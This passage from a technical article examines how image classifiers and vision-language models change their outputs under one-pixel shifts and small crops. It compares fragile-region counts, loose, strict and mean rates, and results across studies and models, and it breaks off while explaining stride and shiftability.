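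The reverse can also happen. A network might recognise the 75-pixel region and most of the 73-pixel crops, and lose the object only between 73 and 60 pixels. The region could then pass the human criterion without being a strict shrink FRI, because with the smaller step, recognition has to end almost exactly at the region's size. A region can therefore meet either definition without meeting the other, even for the same network and photograph.

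A fixed two-pixel step is also a harsher test for small regions than for large ones. It removes 1.3 percent of the area of a 300-pixel crop but about four times that share of a 75-pixel crop. A 20 percent step is proportionally the same at every size.

The FRI definitions do not include loss of resolution. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, 2022) describes FRIs as patches whose classification may change after a small shift or a "small resolution reduction". This is a misreading, though an easy one, since the human search did include coarser copies. Shrinking a crop removes its edges and leaves the detail in the rest unchanged, so a region could pass every shrink test and still become unrecognisable to the network if it were slightly blurred.

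### One network or many observers

The difference in threshold affects what a sharp drop means. People's recognition rate for a patch comes from many observers, whereas a single trained network is either right or wrong on a given crop. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum point out that accuracy in machine vision usually means the share of different images that one network gets right.

Their experiment shows how much this matters. They took images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes and trained a separate model for each of 16 patch sizes, from the full image down to 2 by 2 pixels in steps of two pixels a side. Each model scores every patch of its size for every class, and the highest score of all determines the label for the whole image. If $s_p^c$ is the score of patch $p$ for class $c$, the chosen class is

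$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \max_p s_p^c.$$

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum then looked for the smallest patch size needed to classify each image. They call human minimal images only "locally minimal", because another part of the same picture might contain a smaller recognisable patch. Strict shrink FRIs are local in the same way, since they mark places where a small cut changes the result. A photograph can contain many of them at many sizes.

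When Fonaryov and Lindenbaum averaged over the images in a class, accuracy declined fairly smoothly as the patches shrank. Between one patch size and the next, no class's accuracy fell by more than 0.26 with colour images or 0.45 with greyscale ones. For individual images, though, confidence in the correct class usually fell by more than 0.5 at a single step, and the largest drop per image averaged about 0.6. The size at which this sharp drop occurred varied from image to image, so averaging smoothed it out.

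Some of those drops may come from the change of model, because two separately trained networks can disagree about an image even when the patch size hardly matters. Srivastava and colleagues avoid this by using the same network for both crops. The smoothness of the averages is still a good reason to define fragility region by region, as both FRIs and minimal images do.

A machine search can also follow the human procedure much more closely than strict shrink does. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes one such search with BagNet-33, a network that can classify images as small as 33 by 33 pixels. The search starts from a whole image for which the network gives the correct class a probability above 0.5. The software makes smaller crops and a lower-resolution version, keeps whichever the network classifies best, and repeats. When every reduced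 version falls below 0.5, the last image above that level is the network's minimal image.

This search includes loss of resolution, allows only right-to-wrong changes and stops at a threshold of one half, so it removes three of the differences in the table. The threshold still differs somewhat, because it applies to one network's confidence and not to the share of observers who succeed. The search is also narrower than the human one, because at each step it follows only the best reduced version and not every version that passes the threshold.

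*Five points to check* also notes that Srivastava and colleagues' exhaustive search finds some patches that fit the human definition, among many that do not. Keeping only strict shrink FRIs that are small and correctly classified would bring the two sets closer. Researchers would still have to test the 20 percent cuts and the coarser copy to be sure that a region qualifies.

### Choosing a definition

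For someone who wants to know how exposed a system is to failure, the loose definition is the more useful one. A camera that moves slightly may land on any of the neighbouring crops, and one bad neighbour is enough for an error. It makes sense to leave out regions that the network already gets wrong and to report the share of correct regions with at least one failing neighbour:

$$\frac{\text{number of regions with } c(r)=1 \text{ and } c(r')=0 \text{ for some } r' \in N(r)}{\text{number of regions with } c(r)=1}.$$

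In the worked example with four neighbours, three of the four correct inner regions, or 75 percent, have a failing neighbour, compared with a loose rate of 89 percent. A random shift from one of those four regions leads to a failure in 8 cases out of 16, or 50 percent, so neither rate is the probability of an error after a random shift.

Strict shrink is better suited to locating the limit of recognition. If a network recognises a region but fails on every slightly smaller crop, the region contains barely enough for a correct label, and comparing the crops can help identify what the network needed. A strict shift FRI is harder to interpret this way. The network is right at one position and wrong at every position around it, although they all contain almost the same content, so the single correct label may be due more to luck than to recognition.

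## How often fragile regions occur when every crop is tested

Testing every crop of a photograph avoids the main weakness of hand-picked pairs such as the beer bottle, which is that someone chose them. In a study published in 2019, Srivastava and colleagues did this for 500 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet's validation set, a collection of 50,000 labelled pictures not used for training. The photographs came from ten broad categories: dogs, snakes, monkeys, fish, vegetables, musical instruments, boats, land vehicles, drinks and furniture. The team used the top-5 rule to test three networks from 2014 to 2016: VGG-16, Inception and ResNet.

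Once a network has filled in the correctness maps, software can find the FRIs by comparing the entries, with no further classification. It draws an FRI map, with a white pixel for each region that is an FRI and a black pixel for each that isn't. The share of white pixels is the FRI rate for that photograph, crop size and type of FRI.

Almost all the computation goes into filling in the correctness maps. For a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, the two maps needed to find shrink FRIs at P = 0.2 take about 258,000 runs of the network. Srivastava and colleagues also show maps for P = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and all four sizes would take about 533,000 runs. Using eight Nvidia K80 graphics processors in parallel, they searched each photograph in about five minutes, or all 500 in nearly 42 hours. They don't say whether the five minutes covers every crop size or only one, so the whole experiment may have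 taken several times longer.

### The counts for ResNet

ResNet, the newest of the three networks, was also the most fragile. At P = 0.2, almost 8% of regions were loose shrink FRIs, meaning that at least one two-pixel cut flipped the result, and about 0.4% were strict shrink FRIs, meaning that every such cut did. At P = 0.8, almost 2% were loose shrink FRIs. In a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, these rates would amount to roughly 10,000 loose and 500 strict FRIs at P = 0.2, and 300 loose ones at P = 0.8.

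The published text describes FRIs as "8 times more" frequent in small regions (P = 0.2) than in large ones (P = 0.8), but the rates it reports, 2 in 25 (8 percent) and 1 in 50 (2 percent), differ by a factor of four. Perhaps "8 times" was a mistake for "8 percent".

For the strict rate, Srivastava and colleagues write that ResNet will misclassify 1 in 250 regions when they are slightly shrunk. That figure may include flips from wrong to right, which were about as common as flips from right to wrong. If it does, only about 1 in 500 regions goes from right to wrong whichever way it is shrunk.

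Even the 8 percent is hard to translate into a risk of failure. ResNet classified about half of these FRIs, or 4 percent of all regions, correctly, but at least one cut would make it misclassify them. The share of correctly classified regions at risk depends on how many regions ResNet classified correctly, which Srivastava and colleagues do not report for ImageNet. If ResNet was right on 40 percent of the small crops, one correct region in ten was at risk, compared with one in five if it was right on 20 percent.

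The average also doesn't show where the FRIs are. Many small crops contain none of the object, and a network produces no FRIs in areas where it is wrong at every position. Srivastava and colleagues found that FRIs usually lie within the object's outline, so the rate there must be higher than the average for the whole photograph. They also found some in the background, and they suggest this is because networks can guess a label from scenery that often accompanies an object.

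### Why so many strict FRIs?

A strict rate of 1 in 250 may look small beside the loose rate, but it means that about one loose FRI in 20 is also strict. Cuts that flipped the result independently of one another would almost never produce a strict FRI. As an illustration, suppose that a region has nine possible smaller crops and that each flips the result with probability $q$, whatever the others do. A loose rate of 8 percent then gives

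$$1-(1-q)^9 = 0.08, \qquad q \approx 0.0092.$$

The chance that all nine flip is $q^9$, or about $5 \times 10^{-19}$. The measured rate of 0.004 is about sixteen orders of magnitude higher. If the team used only the four corner crops, the same calculation gives about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, still roughly 20,000 times below the measured rate.

This rules out independent flips, but the assumption was never realistic. All nine comparisons involve the same original region, so a single odd result there can cause nine flips at once. A second illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose instead that the network's errors are independent and that it gets each crop wrong with probability $e$. A region is then a loose FRI unless the network gets all ten crops right or all ten wrong:

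$$1-(1-e)^{10}-e^{10} = 0.08, \qquad e \approx 0.0083.$$

The strict rate is now $e(1-e)^9 + (1-e)e^9$, or about 0.8 percent, twice the measured rate. ResNet was surely wrong on far more than 1 percent of such small crops, so this model is not realistic either. But isolated errors in an otherwise correct part of the map, or isolated successes in an incorrect part, would have the same effect.

The network could also fail on all nine crops for the same reason. Resizing magnifies each crop slightly more than the original region, and that extra magnification may cause the failures. The strict count therefore doesn't show that each of these regions contains a critical feature that every crop destroys, as some human minimal images seem to.

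### Crop size and resizing

FRIs became less common as crops grew, for all three networks and all four types. Srivastava and colleagues expected this because a change of one or two pixels is proportionally larger in a small region, and because a large region usually contains more of the features that identify an object. The following figures are for a 500 by 375 pixel photograph and a network with a 224 by 224 pixel input.

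| P | Side in pixels | Share of the photograph's area | Area replaced by a one-pixel shift | Area removed by a two-pixel shrink | Magnification by resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75 | 3% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 3.0 times |
| 0.4 | 150 | 12% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 1.5 times |
| 0.6 | 225 | 27% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 1.0 times |
| 0.8 | 300 | 48% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.75 times |

When P falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the share of the crop that a shrink removes grows about fourfold, and so does ResNet's loose shrink rate. Two crop sizes are too few to establish that the rate is proportional to the share removed, but the similar growth means that the higher rate for small crops need not reflect any special weakness in how the network handles them. The table also shows that a region at P = 0.8 covers less than half the area of this photograph. It could cover at most 64 percent of a square one, although Srivastava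 and colleagues describe such a region as covering almost the entire image.

The examples suggest that small and large crops also fail in different circumstances. At P = 0.2, FRIs often lie near the edge of an object and contain only a fraction of it. At P = 0.6, they contain more of the object but tend to include several objects, or something the network has no label for, such as a person. A small change to these larger crops may switch the network's label from one object to another, although a handful of examples can't establish that.

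Small and large crops also differ in magnification, and the team's test with unresized crops of 224 by 224 pixels only partly addresses this. The team says the results were the same as with resizing but gives no figures.

This control is good evidence that shifts cause flips even without resizing. It is weaker evidence about shrinks, because a 222-pixel crop is too small for the input and has to be enlarged or padded. It also doesn't show how much magnification adds to the fragility of small crops, since a 224-pixel crop is medium-sized in a typical photograph.

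In a further test on a small network, the team left small crops at their original size and filled the rest of the input with zeros. FRIs behaved much as they did with enlarged crops. Small crops can therefore be fragile without being enlarged, at least in that network, though enlarging them may still make them more fragile.

### Attempts to reduce fragility on CIFAR-10

The small network was a version of AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The team trained it on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and used the top-1 rule. Because the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, they could retrain the network many times and see which changes reduced the number of FRIs.

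They began with a network trained without any of the usual aids to generalisation, then added these one at a time and in combination. One, crop augmentation, adds crops above a chosen minimum size to the training images, so the network learns from partial views like those in the test. The others were forms of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training images too closely. Weight decay penalises large weights. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Distortions create extra training images by mirroring the originals or altering their brightness and contrast.

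Crop augmentation and regularisation each clearly reduced the number of loose shift FRIs at every crop size. The reduction was largest for 12-pixel crops, at more than 12 percent (probably percentage points) for each method. Dropout was the most effective single regulariser. Loose shrink FRIs also became less common, but many of both types remained.

These measures are unlikely to help the ImageNet networks further because, as Srivastava and colleagues note, the developers of those networks had already used them. The ResNet counts therefore already reflect their effect, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that ResNet would have been even more fragile without them.

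The experiments are less useful for judging how fragile networks are to barely visible changes. In a 12-pixel crop, a one-pixel shift replaces over 8 percent of the picture, about as much as a six-pixel shift in a 75-pixel crop. Shortening the 12-pixel crop's sides by two pixels removes 31 percent of its area, close to the 36 percent removed by shortening them by 20 percent. A person might well notice such a change, so a network's response to it is not necessarily an error.

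### A network with a sharper centre

Human vision is sharpest at the centre of gaze and becomes coarser with distance from it, called eccentricity. Chen, Roig Noguera and colleagues built this property into a classifier in *Eccentricity dependent deep neural networks* (2017). Srivastava and colleagues trained a version of this classifier to test whether a design closer to the human eye would be less fragile. It took two views of each CIFAR-10 image, one of 20 by 20 pixels at full resolution and one of the whole image at half resolution, and combined them in the first convolutional layer.

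This network had fewer FRIs but was still severely affected. It copies only one feature of human vision, and an image 32 pixels wide leaves little room for centre and surround to differ. The result is therefore a weak test of whether eccentricity helps make human object recognition more stable.

Sanjana Srivastava pursued the idea in her MIT master's thesis, *On foveation of deep neural networks* (2019), using an "inverted pyramid" that turns one picture into several views at different scales before it reaches the network. She reports that networks given these views were more robust to uninformative background than networks given ordinary images, and that the method could reduce the training data they need. Robustness to background is a different measure from the FRI rate, although it could matter for FRIs that lie outside an object.

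### When very small crops look less fragile

On ImageNet, smaller crops always had more FRIs. On CIFAR-10, the rate rose as crops shrank to about 20 pixels, then fell. At 12 and 16 pixels, the network classified so few regions correctly that there were fewer opportunities for a flip between right and wrong, so the lower rate does not show that the network was more stable on the smallest crops.

As an extreme case, suppose that a network picks one of ten labels at random for every crop. Two neighbouring crops will get different labels 90 percent of the time. But a flip requires one label to be correct and the other incorrect, which happens only 18 percent of the time ($2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$). Most of the label changes are from one wrong label to another, which a correctness map does not show.

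The smallest crops were again the most fragile when Srivastava and colleagues counted label changes for their experiment on pooling.

The link between accuracy and FRIs also makes the improvement from crop augmentation and regularisation more convincing. Both methods raised accuracy on small crops. Where a network is usually wrong, extra correct regions create more opportunities for flips, yet the FRI rate at 12 pixels fell. The network must therefore have become more consistent between neighbouring crops as well as more accurate.

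### Detectors and newer models

The main counts come from one collection of photographs and three networks that are about a decade old. At P = 0.2, 500 photographs yield tens of millions of crops, but neighbouring crops are almost identical, so the precision of the rates depends mainly on the number of photographs.

There are no FRI counts for object detectors, only selected examples from YOLO. Counting FRIs would require a rule for when two sets of boxes differ enough to matter, since a box can move slightly or a second object can go undetected while the main label stays correct.

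Nobody appears to have repeated the exhaustive count with models from 2025 or 2026. Follow-up has been limited overall. In April 2026, a university record of the paper by Srivastava and colleagues listed 19 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. Newer studies examine related questions with different tests, so they can show whether sensitivity to small changes persists but can't update the rates of 8 percent and 1 in 250.

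Shifman and Weiss come closest to a correctness map for newer models. They tested crops of one photograph at 32 by 32 neighbouring positions and recorded which training photograph was closest to each crop in the model's internal representation. For a picture of a redshank, a wading bird, DINOv2 matched different crops to four different photographs, although every crop contained the bird. They found similar changes after one-pixel shifts in Open-CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text. These are selected examples and involve no labels, so they don't measure how often fragile regions occur.

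*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that all the newer classifiers it tested were robust to moving the crop along the longer side of each photograph, though less so to changes of scale. It compared ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with vision transformers, including versions trained on pictures and text. Because it measured overall performance at each position, the FRI rate could still be substantial. In 2025, Michaeli and Soudry counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly after every crop shift in a given range. They found that accuracy still fell, most of all for a standard vision transformer.

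Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, are also affected. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports significant instability in every model tested, including leading commercial ones. In one example, a cyclic shift of two pixels changed a model's answer from "yes" to "no". The model's confidence changed a lot, so the two answers were not nearly tied. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) also found that translations could change such models' answers, even though their internal representations stayed very similar on average.

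## Measuring fragility by random and worst-case shifts

A network has to classify more than 100,000 crops of a single photograph to fill in one correctness map. Most later studies use a test that needs less computation. They take one version of each photograph, change it slightly once or a few times, and count how often the network's output changes. These percentages depend heavily on which changes the researchers allow and what they count as the output.

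### One fixed change per photograph

Azulay and Weiss tested six convolutional networks this way, three from the software package Keras and three from PyTorch. They used 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and four ways of making two pictures that differ by one pixel:

| Test | First picture | Second picture |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | A square of random size and position, resized for the network | The same square moved one pixel diagonally |
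| Black surround | The photograph, 100 pixels on its shorter side, at a random place in a black square | The photograph moved by one pixel |
| Filled surround | The same, with blended colours in place of black | The photograph moved by one pixel |
| Rescaling | The same as for the black surround | The photograph enlarged from 100 to 101 pixels |

They report two numbers for each test. The probability of a top-1 change is the share of pairs in which the network's top label changes. The mean absolute change follows the label that came top in the first picture and averages how far its confidence moves, up or down. If $p_i$ is that confidence for photograph $i$, $p'_i$ the confidence in the same label after the change, and $n$ the number of photographs, then

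$$\text{mean absolute change} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p'_i - p_i|.$$

For the crop and black-surround tests, the results were:

| Network | Crop: top label changes | Crop: mean absolute change | Black surround: top label changes | Black surround: mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 0.038 | 18% | 0.060 |
| VGG-16 (Keras) | 5% | 0.027 | 11% | 0.030 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 0.040 | 20% | 0.086 |
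| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 0.058 | 29% | 0.093 |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 0.045 | 19% | 0.079 |

The two versions of ResNet-50 have nominally the same design, but the Keras version changed its label more than twice as often in the crop test. The difference probably comes from how each package trained the network or prepares its images. A rate reported for "ResNet-50" therefore applies only to the version tested.

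The study's best-known figure, a 30 percent chance that a one-pixel shift or rescaling changes the label, comes from small photographs in a large frame. When Azulay and Weiss enlarged the photograph to about 220 pixels, nearly filling the frame, the rate fell to roughly 10 percent for both. The crop test is therefore the better guide for ordinary pictures. In that test, most of the networks in the table changed their label about 6 percent of the time.

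Azulay and Weiss added the mean absolute change to check whether labels were changing only because the top two were almost tied. This measure is only partly informative because it averages over all photographs, including those that keep their label. For the PyTorch ResNet-50, a mean of 0.04 could arise if every photograph's confidence moved by four percentage points, so that only near-ties changed label. It could also arise if confidence moved by about 65 points for each of the 6 percent of photographs that changed label and not at all for the rest. Averaging only over the photographs that changed label would have distinguished the two cases. Individual examples in the study do show large drops, so near-ties can't be the whole explanation.

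Each test allows only one change, so the loose, strict and mean rates are the same. The figure is easiest to read as a mean rate, which is the chance that an arbitrary small change alters the label.

### Random shifts and the worst shift

Shifman and Weiss tried a whole set of shifts on each image, which let them report two different rates. Let $T(I,\Delta)$ be image $I$ after a shift $\Delta$, and let $f$ be the network's output. The square brackets below equal 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average:

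$$\text{consistency} = \mathbb{E}_{I,\Delta}\big[f(I) = f(T(I,\Delta))\big]$$

$$\text{worst-case robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\min_{\Delta}\,\big[f(I) = f(T(I,\Delta))\big]\Big]$$

Consistency averages over images and shifts. The formula and the results give the probability that the output stays the same after a shift, although the accompanying text describes consistency as the probability that the output will change. Shifman and Weiss call the second measure adversarial robustness because it assumes an opponent who picks the most damaging shift for each image. The opponent can choose only small shifts and can't alter any pixels.

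The minimum is 1 only if the output stays the same under every allowed shift. One minus worst-case robustness is therefore the share of images whose output changes under at least one shift, which is a loose rate. One minus consistency is a mean rate. Replacing the minimum with a maximum would give one minus the strict rate, since the maximum is 0 only when every shift changes the output. Neither Shifman and Weiss nor Azulay and Weiss report a strict rate.

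Shifman and Weiss moved the standard ImageNet crop within 1,000 photographs in which the object lies inside every possible crop. A random one-pixel shift changed ResNet-50's label 5.5 percent of the time (a consistency of 94.50 percent), close to the 6.1 percent that Azulay and Weiss found for the PyTorch version with random crops. At least one such shift changed the label for 13.6 percent of the photographs (a worst-case robustness of 86.45 percent).

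Dividing the mean rate by the loose rate shows how exposed the vulnerable photographs are. Among photographs with at least one damaging shift, about 41 percent of the shifts change the label. The one-pixel set includes diagonals, so that is roughly three of the eight neighbouring positions. If the same number of label changes had fallen at random across photographs and shifts, the loose rate would have been

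$$1 - 0.945^8 \approx 0.36.$$

The measured rate is well under half of that, so the changes cluster in a minority of photographs and the rest are stable under shifts in every direction.

The two published figures also put a ceiling on the missing strict rate. Let $s$ be the share of photographs whose label changes under all eight shifts. The other vulnerable photographs each change under at least one shift in eight, so if the eight shifts are equally likely,

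$$s + \frac{0.1355 - s}{8} \le 0.055, \qquad s \le 0.044.$$

The strict rate could be anything from zero to 4.4 percent. Researchers who already have the output for every shift could report it without running the network again.

Allowing longer shifts widens the gap between the two measures. Shifts of up to nine pixels give 360 possible positions instead of eight. ResNet-50's mean rate rises only from 5.5 to 8.4 percent, but its loose rate more than doubles, from 13.6 to 30.2 percent. As with FRIs, allowing more changes can only raise the loose rate, so a worst-case figure is hard to interpret without knowing the range of shifts allowed.

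### Why these rates differ from FRI counts

A loose rate from this kind of test and the loose FRI rate of a correctness map measure different things, even for the same network. Shifman and Weiss count every label change, whereas Srivastava and colleagues count only flips under the top-5 rule.

The tests also sample different regions. An FRI count covers every position of a crop, while Shifman and Weiss start from one large crop per photograph, with P = 224/256 = 0.875, and always keep the object in view. ResNet's loose shrink rate of almost 2 percent at P = 0.8 and its 13.6 percent rate for shifts here come from different changes, scoring rules and regions, so we can't conclude from them that shifts are several times as harmful as shrinks.

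### Labels and nearest neighbours

Shifman and Weiss also counted how often a shift changed a picture's nearest neighbour. This is the photograph, out of 1,300 others of the same class, whose internal representation in the network is closest to the picture's. Each representation is a list of several hundred to about two thousand numbers.

The following figures give the percentage of one-pixel shifts (mean) or photographs (loose) for which the output changed:

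| Model | Label: mean rate | Label: loose rate | Nearest neighbour: mean rate | Nearest neighbour: loose rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 24.0 | 53.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 3.9 | 10.2 | 16.9 | 40.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1 | 5.7 | 13.7 | 34.4 |
| Open-CLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 18.0 | 43.0 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

DINOv2 kept its label under every one-pixel shift for 93.45 percent of photographs, but kept its nearest neighbour for only 62.42 percent. Depending on the measure, a one-pixel shift changes this model's output 2.4 percent or 37.6 percent of the time. The study's abstract reports approximately 40 percent for leading models, based on the highest column of the table. That column measures changes in the nearest neighbour, the more sensitive output, under the most damaging of eight shifts.

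The choice of output also affects how models compare. Open-CLIP and ResNet-50 are about equally fragile when judged by label, since a gap of one percentage point is within sampling error for 1,000 photographs, but Open-CLIP is clearly steadier when judged by nearest neighbour. The label comparison is a little uneven because the study measured Open-CLIP's accuracy by finding similar stored photographs and ResNet-50's with an ordinary trained classifier.

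Measuring changes in the internal representation as well as the label is useful because other software often uses the representation directly, for example to search for similar pictures. A stable label doesn't guarantee that such software will behave stably, but if the representation doesn't change at all, the label can't change either.

A new nearest neighbour is weak evidence of a large change in the representation. All 1,300 candidates belong to one class, and two photographs of golf balls may be almost equally close to a third. A tiny change in the representation can then switch which one is nearest, just as a tiny change in confidence can swap two nearly tied labels. The abstract describes a "significant change" in the representation, but the test records only whether the nearest neighbour changed, not how far the representation moved.

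*Same Answer, Different Representations* measured that distance in a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B. Shifts of 4 to 16 pixels moved the representation of the model's answer by an average of 4 percent of the distance between unrelated pictures. The comparison is indirect, because the model is different and photographs of one class lie closer together than unrelated ones. Still, it suggests that many nearest-neighbour changes could come from small movements. The label columns are the relevant ones for measuring how often a classifier names an object differently.

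### Vision-language models

Two recent papers, *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* and *Same Answer, Different Representations*, apply mean and loose rates to models that answer questions about pictures. In both, the mean rate is the share of altered pictures that change the model's answer, and the loose rate is the share of original pictures for which at least one alteration changes the answer.

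Both studies cyclically shifted pictures left or right by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels. They also added blank borders of the same widths or cut that many pixels off every side. Another test shrank the picture to 90 percent of its size and padded it back to the original dimensions. The questions had short or fixed answers, such as "yes", "no" or a multiple-choice letter. All figures are percentages. The last three rows come from *Same Answer, Different Representations*, which used a different set of questions.

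| Model | Shift: mean | Shift: loose | Pad or crop: mean | Pad or crop: loose | 90 percent size, padded: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 4 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5 | 14 | 5 | 13 | 6 |
| InternVL | 5 | 14 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 8 | 24 | 8 | 21 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 6 | 17 | 7 | 17 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 17 | 7 | 17 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 19 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
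| Qwen3-VL 2B | 6.2 | 16.8 | 6.5 | 16.9 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 9.7 | 22.9 | 10.2 | 24.9 | 11.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 14.5 | 35.5 | 15.4 | 38.4 | 17.8 |

These models are clearly still sensitive to small changes. The two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were no steadier than most of the freely available ones, although they were tested on only 560 pictures. Both are now old, and these results don't show how the leading systems of late 2026 behave.

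These rates can't be compared with those for one-pixel shifts because these changes are larger. The smallest shift in the table is four pixels, and cutting four pixels off every side reduces the image's width and height by eight pixels each, four times the two-pixel shrink in the FRI definition. A 10 percent reduction in size is about ten times the change from 100 to 101 pixels. Neither study gives a rate for shifts of one or two pixels.

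The same nominal shift can differ in size between models. LLaVA-1.5 reduces its input to 336 by 336 pixels, so a four-pixel shift in a picture 1,024 pixels wide shrinks to about 1.3 pixels before it reaches the network. This may partly explain why LLaVA-1.5 has the lowest rates in the table. *Same Answer, Different Representations* acknowledges the problem and compares model families only on which kinds of change do the most harm.

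A test called "scale" may also leave the size of objects unchanged. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, the scale test shrinks the picture to 90 percent and then enlarges it to its original size, which leaves every object as large as before but slightly blurred. The test changed 7.9 percent of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, so even a slight loss of detail can matter, but it does not measure how the model responds to a change in an object's size.

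Qwen3-VL-2B changed its answer on 6.2 percent of the 27,944 shifted pictures. On 4.7 percent of the pictures, the change was a flip between correct and incorrect, with 694 correct answers becoming incorrect and 618 incorrect answers becoming correct. The other changes, about a quarter of the total, were from one wrong answer to another. The net loss of accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points.

Stability can nonetheless indicate whether an answer is right. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* found that models were far more likely to be correct on questions where their answers were stable. The pattern carried across models, so the researchers could use the stability of small, freely available models to predict which questions large commercial models would get right.

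### Do larger models do better?

Within the ConvNeXt family of classifiers, the large version was steadier than the small one on all four measures. Results for vision-language models were mixed. Qwen2.5-VL changed its answer after at least one shift for 24 percent of pictures with 3 billion parameters and 17 percent with 7 billion. Gemma-3's loose rate under shifts instead rose from 22.9 percent at 4 billion parameters to 35.5 percent at 12 billion, although its accuracy improved from 47 to 53 percent. On a second set of questions, the increase was smaller, from 19.8 to 23.4 percent.

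*Same Answer, Different Representations* concludes that robustness does not improve with size in any of its three model families. Its main figures combine all the tests, including rotated pictures and pictures with misleading text written across them. On that combined measure, the loose rate for Qwen3-VL showed no steady trend, at 37.6 percent for 2 billion parameters, 47.6 percent for 4 billion and 39.7 percent for 8 billion. The study also tested a 32-billion-parameter version but gives that result little weight, because the scoring method lowered the model's accuracy to 44.1 percent.

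Small models can also look stable because their answers don't depend on the picture and so stay the same however far it moves. The smallest LLaVA-OneVision model answered only 33 percent of the questions correctly, so its low rate of changed answers is weak evidence of robust recognition.

*The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem in describing Gemma-3 12B as more brittle than the 4B version. When the researchers replaced ordinary photographs of faces with heavily stylised ones, the larger model's accuracy in matching them fell from 55 to 32 percent, while the smaller model's stayed at about 25 percent. Each question had four options, so the smaller model was only guessing, and stylising the faces could not lower its accuracy.

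### Tests with much larger changes

Several recent benchmarks measure robustness to changes of size or geometry, but their steps are too large to measure one-pixel fragility. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 vision-language models under 133 kinds and strengths of distortion, none of them a shift of a few pixels. Distortions of shape and resampling lowered accuracy the most, by up to 34 percentage points, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6 points on average. They found no simple relation between robustness and the number of parameters.

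The "worst-case drop" is the fall in a model's average accuracy under the single distortion that lowers it most. Worst-case robustness differs because it is measured using the most damaging shift for each image separately. If a left shift breaks 5 percent of a model's correct answers and a right shift breaks a different 5 percent, the worst average drop is 5 percent of those answers, but 10 percent of them fail under at least one shift.

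Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Res-Bench*, put 1,200 questions to eight models at 12 picture sizes. The longer edge ranged from 112 to 1,344 pixels in steps of 112, so the first step doubles the size and even the last adds 9 percent. Reducing a picture to 112 pixels removes a great deal of detail, and a person might fail too. As their main measure of instability, Li and colleagues added up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes:

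$$\text{ACE} = \sum_{i=1}^{11} |\text{Acc}_{i+1} - \text{Acc}_i|.$$

A lower absolute continuous error (ACE) is meant to indicate a more robust model, but the measure also penalises steady improvement. MiniCPM-o-2.6's accuracy rose from 36.3 to 58.5 percent, increasing at almost every step and never falling. Its ACE is 0.222, which is exactly that gain. GPT-4o's ACE is 0.157, of which 0.144 is its overall gain between the smallest and largest pictures. ACE therefore reflects how much a model benefits from extra detail more than how erratically it behaves. Like any measure of average accuracy, it also misses flips that cancel out.

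In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) avoid the cancelling by tracking only the questions that a model answered correctly with the original picture. They enlarged each picture, or the blank canvas around it, by between 1.5 and 6 times, and measured the average share of those answers that stayed correct. When the canvas grew on all sides, larger Qwen3-VL models kept more of their correct answers (87 percent for the 8B version and 83 percent for the 2B version). When the picture itself grew, the 8B version kept 68 percent and the 2B version kept 84 percent. Which model counts as more robust thus depends on whether the canvas or the picture is enlarged.

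The robustness ranking also depends on the formula. In the same experiments, a version of ACE ranks Qwen2-VL-2B as more robust than Qwen3-VL-8B, while the share of surviving correct answers reverses the order. Schild and de Melo trace the difference to what each formula counts. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy changed more from one size to the next, but over the whole range it kept more of its originally correct answers.

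## Why a one-pixel change alters the output

When a crop window moves by one pixel, everything still in view changes position in the network's input, and the crop loses a line of pixels at one edge and gains one at the opposite edge. Either change could alter the predicted label. Srivastava and colleagues attribute fragile recognition largely to the lines lost or gained, and they conclude that it is a different problem from networks' known sensitivity to an object's position.

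### Skipped positions

In a convolutional network without stride, shifting the image shifts the feature maps with it. Away from the edges, the responses $r(x)$ change position $x$ but not value, so their total $\sum_x r(x)$ stays the same. A network that pools over the whole map before classifying the image would therefore be invariant to these shifts.

Stride breaks shift invariance because a one-pixel shift puts different values at the positions the layer keeps. Azulay and Weiss quote a 1992 paper on image filters in which Simoncelli and colleagues warned that only shifts by a multiple of every subsampling factor avoid the problem. These factors multiply across layers, reaching about 45 in InceptionResNetV2, so exact invariance holds for only one in $45^2 = 2{,}025$ possible shifts.

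The pooled total can still survive stride under a weaker condition called shiftability. A response is shiftable if the values that the layer keeps are enough to reconstruct those it skips:

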